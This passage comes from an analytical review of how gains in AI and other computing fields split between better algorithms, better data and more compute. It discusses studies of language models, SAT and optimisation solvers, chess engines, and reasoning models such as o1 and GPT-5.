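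Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already proposed a similar distinction. They call an advance compute-independent if it gives similar gains at low and high compute, and compute-dependent if it gives large benefits at high compute but little benefit, or even harm, at low compute. They classified well-known methods using published results, then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. They measured gain as the number of steps the baseline took divided by the number the modified model took to match the baseline's final loss.

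Layer normalisation is their example of a compute-independent advance. It rescales the numbers inside the network separately for each input, which keeps training steady. In the 2016 paper that introduced it, an LSTM with layer normalisation needed about 60% as many training steps as one without it, a gain of 1.67×. Sanderson and colleagues measured gains of 1.84× in their smaller model and 1.42× in the larger.

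Sanderson and colleagues class multi-query attention as compute-dependent. A standard transformer has several "heads" that retrieve information from earlier text, and each stores its own record of every earlier token. Multi-query attention makes the heads share one record, which saves memory. When Noam Shazeer introduced it in 2019, it cut the time to generate a token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds in one test, while training took about as long as before. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, the gain was 0.67× in the smaller model and 0.93× in the larger, where a figure below 1 means that training became less efficient.

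This is thin evidence for the classification. Multi-query attention is valuable in large models mainly because it makes them more efficient to run, a benefit that measures of training compute don't capture. The percentage gain from layer normalisation, supposedly independent of scale, halved when the model doubled in size. Combining it with rotary encoding and FlashAttention gave a 3.5× gain in the smaller model but only 1.8× in the larger. If gains kept shrinking as models grew, these methods would also depend on scale, but in the opposite direction.

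The published results are also inconsistent. In the larger model, multi-query attention and sparse attention (in which each token looks back at only some of the earlier ones) reached losses of 3.535 and 3.418, both lower than the baseline's 3.542. Their gains should therefore be at least 1 under the study's definition, but the study reports 0.93 and 0.96. Correcting this would strengthen the case that both techniques improve with scale, though a twofold difference in model size is still too small to show much about a trend.

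In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Henry Josephson, who co-authored the study, attributes perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain from algorithms to compute-dependent advances. The study's estimates from published results imply a lower share when gains are measured in logarithms. Multiplying the estimates gives 670× to 3,850× for compute-dependent advances and 2.8× for the others, so the compute-dependent share is 86% to 89%. That is close to the 88% from Gundlach and colleagues, but the agreement isn't strong confirmation, because both totals rely heavily on a large estimated gain from the transformer.

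It is also unclear why the transformer's advantage grows. Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that it can process all the tokens in a passage at once, whereas older networks had to process them in order. This makes much better use of many chips, but it saves time rather than operations, so it can't by itself explain a gap measured in FLOP.

### How far can small experiments be extrapolated?

Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, but their reconstruction applies to runs about 100,000 times larger, so small errors in the scaling exponents become large errors in the gain. When they varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. When they varied the exponents without holding that loss fixed, the gain ranged from 17× to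 2.16 million×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout, so that finding is more robust than the estimate of the total gain.

The abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* on the conference website gives a total of 6,930×, about twice the latest figure, but scale-dependent changes account for close to 90% of the total in both versions.

The results also depend on a single LSTM design, with one layer and passages of 128 tokens. Gundlach and colleagues had reason to use one layer, since a two-layer version did worse at every size they tested. But a developer with a 2023 budget and no transformers would presumably have worked hard to make LSTMs scale. Gundlach and colleagues found little earlier research on how LSTMs scale and accept that better settings could narrow the gap with transformers. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned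 descendant of the LSTM reaches a lower training loss than transformers for the same compute. This doesn't change the gap between transformers and the LSTMs of 2017, but it suggests that the gap reflects the particular design and how much work had gone into it, rather than a fixed limit on networks that read text in order.

The finding that gains from other components hardly depend on scale is also uncertain. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) warns that architectural differences can nearly disappear in carefully tuned models with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens. Such a run uses nearly 10²¹ FLOP, thousands of times more than training the largest LSTM here, so a null result at a smaller scale doesn't rule out a difference at the frontier.

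The gains from mixture-of-experts probably depend on compute. Gundlach and colleagues assign it a constant 2× gain, but Forethought cites two studies in which its advantage grows with compute, one estimating 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at 10²⁰. Using 7× instead of 2× would raise the reconstructed total to about 12,000× and the share from scale-dependent changes to 97%.

For this reason, developers try to measure trends as well as gains. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its developer tested every proposed change to the training method or data on a "ladder" of increasingly large models. At each size, the team calculated how much compute the baseline would need to match the modified model's loss, and it accepted only changes that reliably helped across sizes. A ladder can identify a method whose advantage grows with scale, provided the advantage has begun to appear in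 the largest model tested. Josephson cites the researcher Tom Davidson's argument that labs can extrapolate in this way without constant frontier-scale runs. Josephson responds that what large labs call a small experiment now uses far more compute than most other researchers have.

It's also unclear what total a good reconstruction should reach. Whitfill suggests that selection bias may have inflated the rate behind the 22,000-fold estimate. If it did, a total that matched the estimate would be too high.

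### How much of it is data?

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data or post-training, and they leave data out of their total because the estimates are so uncertain. In one study they cite, most historical web datasets are within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, but the study claims 10× for its own best dataset.

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that this omits the main cause of recent gains. He says Alibaba's Qwen3 models have nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 but perform vastly better, almost entirely because of their data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions resembling the tests that developers care about. Qwen3's dataset was also bigger, so some of its advantage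 comes from compute. Millidge gives no detailed measurements and calls his case "theoretically just vibes", though he says he is fairly sure of it from experience.

He proposed a direct test in which a 2022 method and a 2025 method are each trained on both 2022 data and 2025 data, all with the same compute. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) ran a larger version. They combined seven training recipes, from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo 2 in 2025, with seven public datasets from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Because loss on different datasets isn't comparable, they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data was worth 12.0× and the newer recipe 3.7×.

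They describe these gains as mostly independent, because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. But their compute figures show a large overlap. The separate gains, 12.0× from data and 3.7× from the recipe, multiply to 44×, whereas the joint improvement they measured, 1.57× a year for six years, is only about 15×. On a log scale, data accounts for 92% of the joint gain if counted first and 52% if counted last, and its Shapley share, the average of the two, is 72%. Data contributes more than the recipe in either order, but how much more is uncertain.

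*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) provides similar evidence from a larger run. It compares its developer's old and new data recipes by training a 10-billion-parameter model on 300 billion tokens with each. The model trained on the new data scored higher on every group of benchmarks, with the largest gains in mathematics and code. The new recipe reserves at least 15% of the training data for each of those subjects, so some of the improvement may come from a mix of text better suited to the tests.

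Gains from better data might shrink at frontier scale. Patel and Han suggest that small models benefit most from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste, while a large model may do better with more text of lower average quality. They also think better architectures may help mainly by preventing large runs from breaking down, which a small experiment can't measure. Forethought cites a paper claiming that, with enough compute, it's best not to filter at all. Filtering is only one way to improve data, and neither source tests the expert-written examples that companies now buy.

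Steve Byrnes tries to fit these accounts together in the February 2026 revision of *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. He separates five kinds of improvement:

- The learning algorithm itself. Apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he guesses that this has improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year.
- Methods that make long passages of text practical. He considers these important but can't put a number on them.
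- Optimisations for particular hardware. These can save a lot of money but eventually reach a ceiling, since a chip can't run at more than 100% of its capacity.
- Better data, including expert-written examples and text generated by larger models.
- Changes that he doesn't think efficiency can measure well, such as training on human feedback and long reasoning before an answer.

As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, Andrej Karpathy's small open-source model, which matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests that the reduction might combine 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisations and 8× from data. On a logarithmic scale, data would account for 33% of the saving, hardware for 28%, learning algorithms for 25% and optimisations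 for 14%. He chose the factors to show that his account could fit the total, and he says he has no experience of training language models. Still, his guesses of 8× for data and 5× for algorithms are fairly close to what Patel and Han later measured over almost the same period.

One reader argued that synthetic data should count as an algorithmic gain because better algorithms produce it, as when AlphaGo Zero generated its own training games. Others listed many inventions that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, such as the Muon optimiser. A reply on behalf of the paper said that these inventions fall outside the period it covers, which ends in mid-2023.

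The explanations based on scale and on data are compatible, partly because they concern different measures. Ho and colleagues derived their figure of 22,000 from perplexity, whereas Millidge, and Patel and Han, are mainly interested in benchmark scores, which probably respond more strongly to data chosen for the task. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho favours data as the explanation for the most recent gains, because capabilities kept improving in a year when training compute hardly grew, and scale-dependent methods become more valuable only as compute grows. But he isn't convinced that either explanation fully accounts for the measured rates. Better data could also steepen the scaling curve, in which case its value would depend on compute too.

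## Old software on new machines: why the split differs between fields

Nobody has trained an LSTM at the scale of today's largest models, so estimates of what old methods could do with new compute come from formulas and small experiments. In some older branches of computing, the full experiment is easy to run. An equation solver or a classical chess program needs no training, so anyone who can find the old program and an old computer can test both the old and new programs on both the old and new machines. This swap test measures all four states in the Shapley calculation, including the two that regression studies have to infer.

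### Logic problems on a 1999 computer

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran a swap test on SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false values for a set of variables makes a logical formula true. They took three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, and ran them on a Pentium III computer from 1999 and a Xeon server bought in 2019. Each solver had 15 minutes per problem, and there were 200 problems. These are the average numbers solved:

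| | Old solvers | New solvers |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 computer | 53 | 94 |
| 2019 computer | 80 | 191 |

Fichte and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have mattered at least as much as better hardware. Hardware accounts for 20% of the improvement if counted first and 70% if counted last, which average to a Shapley share of 45%. About half of the improvement (70 of 138 problems) is interaction, the gain from combining better hardware and better algorithms beyond what each adds alone. Measuring the improvement in log-odds doesn't remove the interaction, and hardware's share then ranges from 15% to 78%.

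Some solvers that Donald Knuth wrote to represent different periods suggest that the interaction arises because some methods benefit more than others from a faster computer. His plain backtracking solver, the standard type until the late 1990s, solved 6 problems on the old computer and 4 on the new one. His solver of the type that replaced it, which records a new constraint whenever it reaches a dead end, went from 31 to 98. The plain solver did solve 45 on the new computer when a preprocessor simplified the problems first.

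New solvers can also depend on new machines. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved 195 problems on the new computer but only 77 on the old one, where the 2016 solver Glucose solved 106. Fichte and colleagues suspect that MapleSat19's designers had tuned it strongly to modern hardware.

The test probably understates hardware's contribution. Old computers offered little parallel processing, so the test included only solvers that run on a single core, which left most of the 2019 server idle. The result also depends on the scoring method. If a problem counts as solved when any solver in a group solves it, the old solvers on the new computer solve 124 problems, as do the new solvers on the old computer, so hardware's Shapley share is exactly 50%.

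### Optimisation problems

Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest set of shipments, when all the costs and constraints are linear. Mixed-integer programming also requires some quantities to be whole numbers, which makes the problems much harder. Koch and colleagues (2022) ran a swap test with solvers from about 2001 and 2020. According to Erdil and Besiroglu's account of the results, hardware became about 20 times faster, while algorithms became about 9 times faster for linear programming and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programming. On a logarithmic scale, hardware accounts for 58% of the 180-fold combined gain in linear programming and 43% of the 1,000-fold gain in mixed-integer programming.

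These shares leave out much of what users gained. According to Ho and colleagues, 62% of the problems in a recent benchmark used to take more than 24 hours and now take 104 seconds on average. Nobody can calculate a speedup for a problem the old solver never finishes, so researchers have to drop it or record the time limit as the old solver's time. Both choices tend to understate the gain. Hernandez and Brown make this point about an earlier series of solver tests, whose time limit made the older solvers look better than they were. They also note that the chief executive of a solver company designed those tests and had an incentive to show large gains.

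Other estimates are much higher. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold speedup in mixed-integer solvers between 1991 and 2015, not counting faster machines. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined speedup from hardware and algorithms since the early 2000s at three to six orders of magnitude. Koch and colleagues' 1,000-fold gain is at the bottom of that range. If hardware contributed a factor of 20 throughout, its share would fall from 43% at the bottom to 22% at the top.

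### Five fields where compute seems to explain nearly everything

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, used regressions to compare performance with the logarithm of computing power in two games and three practical fields, and reached a very different result. A player rated 200 points above an opponent on Elo, a rating based on game results, can expect to score about three-quarters of the available game points.

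| Field | Gain from ten times the compute | Growth of compute per year | Variation explained | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo | 38% | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo | 95% | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 0.3 to 0.36 °F less error | 51% | 73% to 94% | 18 to 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 145% | 87% | 5 |
| Oil drilling (BP) | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 70% | 85% | 33 |

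The last two rows are weak evidence. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and found usable compute figures for only five models. Two of those are DeepMind's AlphaFold systems, which differed from earlier models in method as well as compute. For oil, the team had hoped to study four companies but kept only BP. The 85% figure applies to what remains after removing the trend towards harder wells.

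The percentages are values of R², so they describe variation among systems rather than shares of progress. In Go, compute grew by 0.29 orders of magnitude a year, which at 246 Elo per tenfold increase comes to 71 Elo a year. Go programs gained an average of 84 Elo a year, so by this calculation compute accounts for about 85% of the progress, compared with an R² of 49%. The two growth rates cover different periods, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two percentages.

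Even the 85% overstates the contribution of compute, because compute is the only explanatory variable in these regressions. Anything that improved alongside it raises its estimated value. Weather forecasters, for example, also gained satellites and better mathematical methods over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures implicitly include the new algorithms needed to use more compute. They defend a causal reading by pointing to experiments in each field, such as the US weather agency's practice of testing whether a longer calculation improves a forecast before it pays for a faster computer. Such tests show that compute helps, but the regressions don't separate its effect from the effects of the improvements that accompanied it.

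### Swapping chess programs

For chess, swap tests can check the regression. The LessWrong contributor Hippke ran one in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), using Rebel 6, a strong program of the mid-1990s that had a rating of 2,415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. Hippke ran Rebel on a modern processor, with about 200 times the compute, for 1,911 games against Stockfish 13, a leading program of 2021. Rebel drew 18 games and lost the rest, which implies a rating of about 2,689. The new hardware therefore added 274 Elo, or 23% of the 1,215-point gap between Rebel on the old machine and Stockfish on the new one.

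Hardware's share is 23% when hardware is counted first, and it would be larger if hardware were counted last. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 lost about 400 Elo when restricted to the compute of a 1997 computer, which was already faster than Rebel's old Pentium.

Rebel gained about 119 Elo for each tenfold increase in compute. In Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), Stockfish 8's rating fell from about 3,400 at 100 billion instructions per second to 2,850 at 68 million, or about 174 Elo per factor of ten. Thompson and colleagues' regression gives a much higher figure, 242, presumably because it includes gains from software that improved along with the machines. With compute growing 38% a year, the two lower figures imply that compute contributed 17 to 24 of the 37.6 Elo a year that chess programs gained between 1957 and 2019, or 44% to 65%. The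 true share may be higher, because extra compute was worth more on the very slow machines of the early decades.

Other tests give results in or near this range. Adamczewski (2022) compared chess programs at a fixed clock speed and, according to Erdil and Besiroglu, found hardware about twice as important as software, which attributes about 67% of the progress to hardware. The blog post *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* cites a test by Bob Hyatt, who wrote the chess program Crafty. The 2010 version of Crafty was 360 Elo stronger than the 1995 version on the same hardware, a gain of 24 Elo a year. The long-run average gain is 37.6 Elo a year, which leaves 36% for hardware.

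Hardware's share also seems to depend on the length of the period. An eightfold increase in compute closed half of the rating gap between Stockfish 3 in 2013 and Stockfish 13 in 2021, compared with 23% over the 25 years or so since Rebel. Hippke attributes this to diminishing Elo returns to compute. A doubling adds about 300 points on a very slow machine but only about 30 after ten more doublings, so over a longer period the old program gains less from each doubling.

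Most of this effect disappears if software gains are also measured in compute. Stockfish 3 needs 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, so the eightfold growth in hardware accounts for 38% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Stockfish 13 plays about as well as Rebel on a modern machine while using 1/800 of the compute. Hardware became 200 times faster over this longer period, so its share is 44%, close to the 38% for the shorter period.

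### Software written for bigger computers

Hippke ran the Rebel test because Paul Christiano had offered prizes for such experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). Christiano wanted to split progress between better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Adaptation could matter if, for example, an old method takes N² steps on a problem of size N and a new one takes 1,000 × N. The new method is slower on problems smaller than 1,000, so researchers with small computers would have had no use for it, but at a size of one million it is 1,000 times faster.

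He proposed measuring how little compute the new program needs to match the old program on the old machine, and how much the old program needs to match the new program on the new machine. If the second factor is much larger than the first, much of the software's advantage comes from adaptation.

For the two versions of Stockfish, Hippke's factors are about 30 and 32, so they show almost no adaptation. But the factor of 30 comes from only ten games, and programmers had only an eightfold increase in compute to adapt to. The evidence of adaptation is stronger over longer periods. Stockfish 8's advantage over 1980s programs shrinks on machines as slow as those of the 1980s. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, needs about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach 3,000 Elo on a 200 MHz Pentium, although such programs can beat classical ones on modern hardware.

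Programs that learn raise a further problem for swap tests. One reader of Christiano's post gave the example of KataGo, a Go program with a trained network. On a single processor core and with almost no search, it reaches an amateur rating of 2,300, which the reader says older programs can't reach even on large clusters of computers. In a swap test, the whole gain would therefore count as software progress. The reader credited hardware instead, because training the network was impractical on older machines. For this reason, Christiano wanted to exclude anything a program had learned with more compute than was practical in the old period. For language models, the relevant compute is mostly training compute, so a fair swap test requires retraining the new model within the old compute budget.

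### Which fields get studied

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) looked for a general pattern across SAT solvers, chess and Go programs, physics simulations, factoring of large numbers, mixed-integer programming and some kinds of machine learning. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so hardware accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the total.

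Fields with dramatic progress are more likely to attract such studies. AI Impacts, a research group that summarised Grace's report, notes that mixed-integer programming drew attention only after its performance had improved, and that other optimisation problems have a patchier record. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation* quotes a 2010 claim by the US president's science advisers that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors. Sherry and Thompson (2021) surveyed more than 100 families of algorithms and found little or no improvement in about half of them, according to Erdil and Besiroglu. Ho and colleagues report that 30% to 43% of the families improved faster than hardware for problems of size one million, and that algorithms mattered more on larger problems.

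### Why the split differs between AI domains

Scaling tends to account for more of the improvement in language models up to 2023 than in image classifiers. Growth in spending explains this difference better than the pace of algorithmic progress does. Training compute grew quickly for language models but only modestly for image classifiers in the first years after AlexNet. The regression studies found nearly the same rate of algorithmic progress in both fields, so that rate can't explain much of the difference.

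Games fit this explanation too. Hippke's comparison of Stockfish versions used processors that each cost less than $1,000, so spending didn't grow, and software accounted for more than 60% of the gain, measured in logarithms. By contrast, Thompson and colleagues estimate that DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power in 2016 as IBM's Deep Blue used to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But across the five fields they studied, compute didn't explain a larger share of the variation where it grew faster. Go had the second-fastest growth in compute and the lowest share, perhaps because developers with similar computers used very different methods.

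The split also depends on whether results keep improving with more compute. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and doubling its resolution in all three dimensions takes eight times the compute. The US weather agency's computing power grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017, and forecasts kept improving by about a third of a degree for each tenfold increase. The loss of language models has likewise fallen steadily as compute has grown by many orders of magnitude. Chess ratings and image accuracy improve less and less with added compute, so over a long period old methods fall behind however much compute they get. The split can also differ between tasks given to the same language models. In Mertens and colleagues' study, better methods counted for somewhat more in competition mathematics than on a test of general knowledge.

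Poor early algorithms leave more room for improvement. Ho and colleagues report that Bixby compared versions of the linear programming solver CPLEX and found speedups of over 1,000-fold between 1988 and 1995. That is about 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.12-fold a year in Koch and colleagues' test of later solvers. The starting point matters just as much in SAT. The old solvers in Fichte and colleagues' main test already learned from dead ends. Two others, Satz and SATO, from 1998 and 2000, solved only 9 and 19 problems on the 2019 computer. If the test had started from them, faster hardware alone would have seemed almost useless. In image recognition, too, the algorithmic share is much larger when the comparison starts from AlexNet rather than from the networks of the mid-2010s. But old fields can still improve a lot. Stockfish's 32-fold software gain over eight years came after half a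 century of work on chess programs.

Limits on data can push researchers towards better algorithms. The rules of Go provide a perfect simulator, so a program with more compute can generate more practice games. A physical robot has to learn from movements that take time. Dorner (2021) studied how many attempts learning programs needed in Atari games and in tasks with simulated bodies, such as walking. Ho and colleagues summarise the results as efficiency doubling every 5 to 18 months, depending on the task and the level of performance. Progress could look slower if measured in FLOP instead of attempts, because some of the methods responsible use more computation per attempt. One such method is to learn a model of the environment and practise inside it. Image recognition lies between Go and robotics. Developers could collect more photographs but not generate them freely, and larger datasets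 contributed less to the improvement than compute did.

Finally, the split can change completely when success means reaching a fixed level. One example compares an older chess program, Rebel, with a newer one, Stockfish, on a 1994 computer and a modern one. For a target rating of 2,500, either the new computer or the new program is enough, so each gets half the credit. For Kasparov's level of about 2,850, Stockfish succeeds on the old computer and Rebel fails on the new one, so software gets all the credit. For 3,400, only the new program on the new computer succeeds, so each again gets half. These ratings come from different lists, so the cut-offs are rough. Hardware gets no credit for reaching Kasparov's level in this desktop comparison, but Deep Blue had beaten him using a great deal of computing power and what Hippke calls simple algorithms by today's standards.

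## Frontier gains from 2024 to 2026: pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference

Developers of language models now spend compute on pretraining, reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. In RL, which comes later, the model attempts problems many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Inference is the computation used to produce each answer. Ten times the compute improves capability by a different amount in each, so "more compute" is no longer a single input that we can compare with "better algorithms".

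The value of the two newer compute budgets, RL and inference, also depends on reasoning training, which is an algorithm. Developers train reasoning models largely with RL, and a model without that training probably gets much less out of a long answer.

The same gain can then be credited to either compute or algorithms. OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024 as the first reasoning model. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, it probably took less than 20% more training compute than GPT-4o, its likely starting point. If only training compute is counted, nearly all of o1's improvement is credited to a better method. But o1 also writes far more tokens per answer, and much of the improvement can be credited to compute if those are counted too. A large part of the gain comes from the interaction between training and longer answers, because the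 training makes long answers helpful and is most valuable when answers are long.

### From GPT-4.5 to GPT-5

With GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI tried to repeat what had worked for earlier GPT models. In *GPT 4.5*, Lockwood quotes the company's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that the team was aiming for another tenfold jump and had to spread the training over several clusters of chips.

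GPT-4.5's extra compute seems to have improved its performance about as much as scaling laws would suggest. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted benchmark scores to pretraining compute for eight Llama 3 models. Meta released these models within eight months of each other, and they probably differed little in efficiency. Assuming GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, its scores were on the fitted trend or slightly above it.

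The capability scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* supports a similar estimate. Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, a gain of 0.49. Ten times the compute raises the score by about 0.39, which is 79% of the gain. The remaining 0.10 corresponds to an efficiency improvement of only 1.8-fold in almost two years, far less than the several-fold a year that most studies report. Either OpenAI's pretraining methods had improved slowly, or GPT-4.5 used less than ten times the compute, or the index doesn't capture all of the larger model's improvements.

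GPT-4.5 was expensive to run, at 15 times GPT-4o's price per input token and 10 times its price per output token. It also had stronger competition than its predecessors. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in an AI newsletter, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. By then, reasoning models had already passed it on the capability scale:

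| Model | Capability | Where the extra compute went |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | Starting point |
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | Perhaps 0.5 to 2.4 times GPT-4's training compute |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | Pretraining, perhaps ten times GPT-4's |
| o1 (high effort) | 2.28 | RL and longer answers |
| o3 (high effort) | 2.51 | About ten times o1's RL compute |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | RL on a scale comparable to pretraining |
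| GPT-5 (high effort) | 2.65 | Post-training on a smaller model than GPT-4.5 |

The entry for Grok 4 comes from a chart that xAI showed at the model's launch in July 2025, and it is hard to reconcile with outside estimates. Epoch AI estimates that training took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3 and about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. If half of Grok 4's total was RL, its pretraining used only about half as much compute as all of Grok 3's training. The chart may measure chip time instead of operations, or one of the estimates may be wrong.

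Epoch AI thinks GPT-5, released in August 2025, very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch roughly estimates that new reasoning techniques let developers get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the newer post-training matches one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older kind.

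This doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to GPT-4.5. Epoch argues that post-training a very large model takes more time and experiments, because the model has to generate its own attempts at every problem. Epoch also says that OpenAI lacked suitable training problems and was under pressure from competitors. The smaller GPT-5 was what OpenAI could finish by August.

OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute nearly doubled from 2024 to 2025, to about $9 billion, so developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5. It is also uncertain which model's final training run used more compute. If GPT-5 used a fifth of Grok 4's compute, as Epoch has estimated, it used about 10²⁶ FLOP. That is less than most hardware-based estimates for GPT-4.5, but more than the 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Epoch once inferred from GPT-4.5's benchmark scores.

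### Faster progress with slower growth in training compute

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90% faster than before. This implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

Training compute can't easily explain the change. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the models that led on capability, including o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. The largest training runs were growing fivefold a year, which would be 56-fold over the same period, but the largest models were often not the best. From GPT-4 to o3, capability rose by 0.91 on the Rosetta scale. A threefold increase in training compute accounts for 0.18 of that, or 20%.

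The other 80% is a residual that contains better methods, better data and all the additional inference compute. The speed-up is dated to April 2024, five months before o1 was released, so it matches the arrival of reasoning models only loosely. However, a break date estimated from a few frontier models is unlikely to be exact.

### What reasoning training was worth

Epoch AI measured the effect of reasoning training as a compute-equivalent gain. It fitted an S-curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's GPT models as a function of pretraining compute, then divided the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score by GPT-4o's compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the gain was about 9. For Anthropic's Claude models, the gains on three science and mathematics benchmarks were between 1 and 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

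On the broader Rosetta scale, o1 scores 0.51 higher than GPT-4o, equivalent to about 21 times the training compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a large reasoning budget, scores 0.25 higher than the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, equivalent to 4.4 times the compute. So Epoch's figure of 10 seems reasonable, but only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

Epoch's estimate is uncertain, partly because outsiders don't know for certain which base model each reasoning model came from. The later GPT models on the fitted curve also had better methods as well as more compute, so the curve is probably too steep. It would then convert a given improvement in score into too little compute, making the estimate too low. When the gain is very large, the equivalent pretraining run may also be hypothetical, because developers may not have enough text for it.

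The gain from reasoning varies by task. On about 10% of the benchmarks for which Epoch had suitable pairs of models, reasoning made essentially no difference, while on most of the others it raised scores by more than five percentage points. It helped a lot in competition mathematics but barely at all in creative writing or in guessing where a photograph was taken. RL works most easily when a program can check the answer, and questions of that kind are overrepresented in benchmarks, so the average over benchmarks may exaggerate how much reasoning helps in ordinary use.

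### Better answers or longer ones

A compute-equivalent gain of 10 includes whatever the model gains by writing more. Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, separated this from the rest using Epoch's data on Anthropic's models. He took Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the reasoning model and, like Epoch, assumed that the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was its base. The procedure has three steps:

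1. Plot the reasoning model's score at several answer lengths against the logarithm of the number of tokens, and fit a line.
2. Read off the line's value at the number of tokens the base model uses. The difference between this value and the base model's score is the gain at equal tokens.
3. Follow the line to the reasoning model's longest answers. This further rise is the gain from more tokens.

On MATH Level 5, the line was 6 percentage points above the base model at equal answer length. Answers up to 30 times as long added another 28 points, so length accounted for 82% of the total 34-point gain.

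| Benchmark | Gain at equal tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The last row, for a mock version of a mathematics olympiad qualifier, is the least reliable because the base model scored close to zero, where a straight line fits poorly. Ord found that with S-curves instead, the gain at equal tokens was still the smaller part of the improvement.

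Epoch had used the same models and attributed about half of the gain to reasoning training and half to longer thinking. It estimated the training share by comparing the base model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking switched off. But even then, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as the base model. The slope of Ord's line for MATH Level 5 implies that doubling the number of tokens adds about 6 percentage points, as much as the whole gain at equal tokens. Epoch also measured the gains as multiples of compute, while Ord measured them in percentage points, so their shares would differ somewhat even if they agreed about everything else.

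One limitation of Ord's method is that it measures the gain from training first and the gain from longer outputs second. Reversing the order would require results for the base model writing 30 times as much, which his data don't include. The next table shows how the split between training and length for MATH Level 5 would depend on how much the base model gained from writing more.

| Base model's gain from 30 times the tokens | Training's Shapley share | Length's Shapley share |
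|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 41% |
| 14 points | 38% | 62% |
| 28 points | 18% | 82% |

Ord's 82% is the Shapley share for longer answers only if the base model would have gained as much from them as the reasoning model did. If the base model would have gained nothing, training gets more than half of the credit, because the extra tokens would not have helped without it.

The truth is probably somewhere between these cases. A base model can use more tokens by brute force, such as by answering many times and choosing the most common answer. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* notes that o1's published curve, plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale, looks much like the curves for brute-force methods. It speculates that o1 does better than brute force, since otherwise it would not have taken so long to develop, but says the published data provide little evidence either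 way.

### How much capability does RL compute buy?

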